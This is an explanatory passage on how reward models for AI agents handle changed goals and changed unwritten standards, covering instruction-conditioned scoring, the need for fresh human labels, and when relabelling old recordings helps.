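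A change in the goal is easiest to handle when it is written into the instruction. *ProcVLM* (2026) shows a robot reward model scoring one video under two instructions, one to put an apple in a basket and the other to also move the basket to the upper corner. The progress curve changed with the instruction, without any retraining. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows why a reward model that takes the goal as input can adapt to some new goals immediately.

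When an unwritten standard changes, correcting the reward model requires new human judgements. For example, a company might decide that a report counts as finished only if every figure has a source, without changing the instructions it gives the agent. Replaying the old labels would then slow down the correction, because they teach the old standard. An audit could miss the problem if its annotators still follow the old guidelines, because they would agree with the old reward model. The people who set the new standard have to label some attempts themselves or rewrite the annotators' guidelines.

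The old recordings are more useful after a change of goal than after a change in the environment. When the goal changes, they still show what the agent did, so people can relabel them without running the agent again, starting with the attempts most likely to change from success to failure. Relabelling old attempts would not help after the spreadsheet update, because the "Saved" message was true in all of them.
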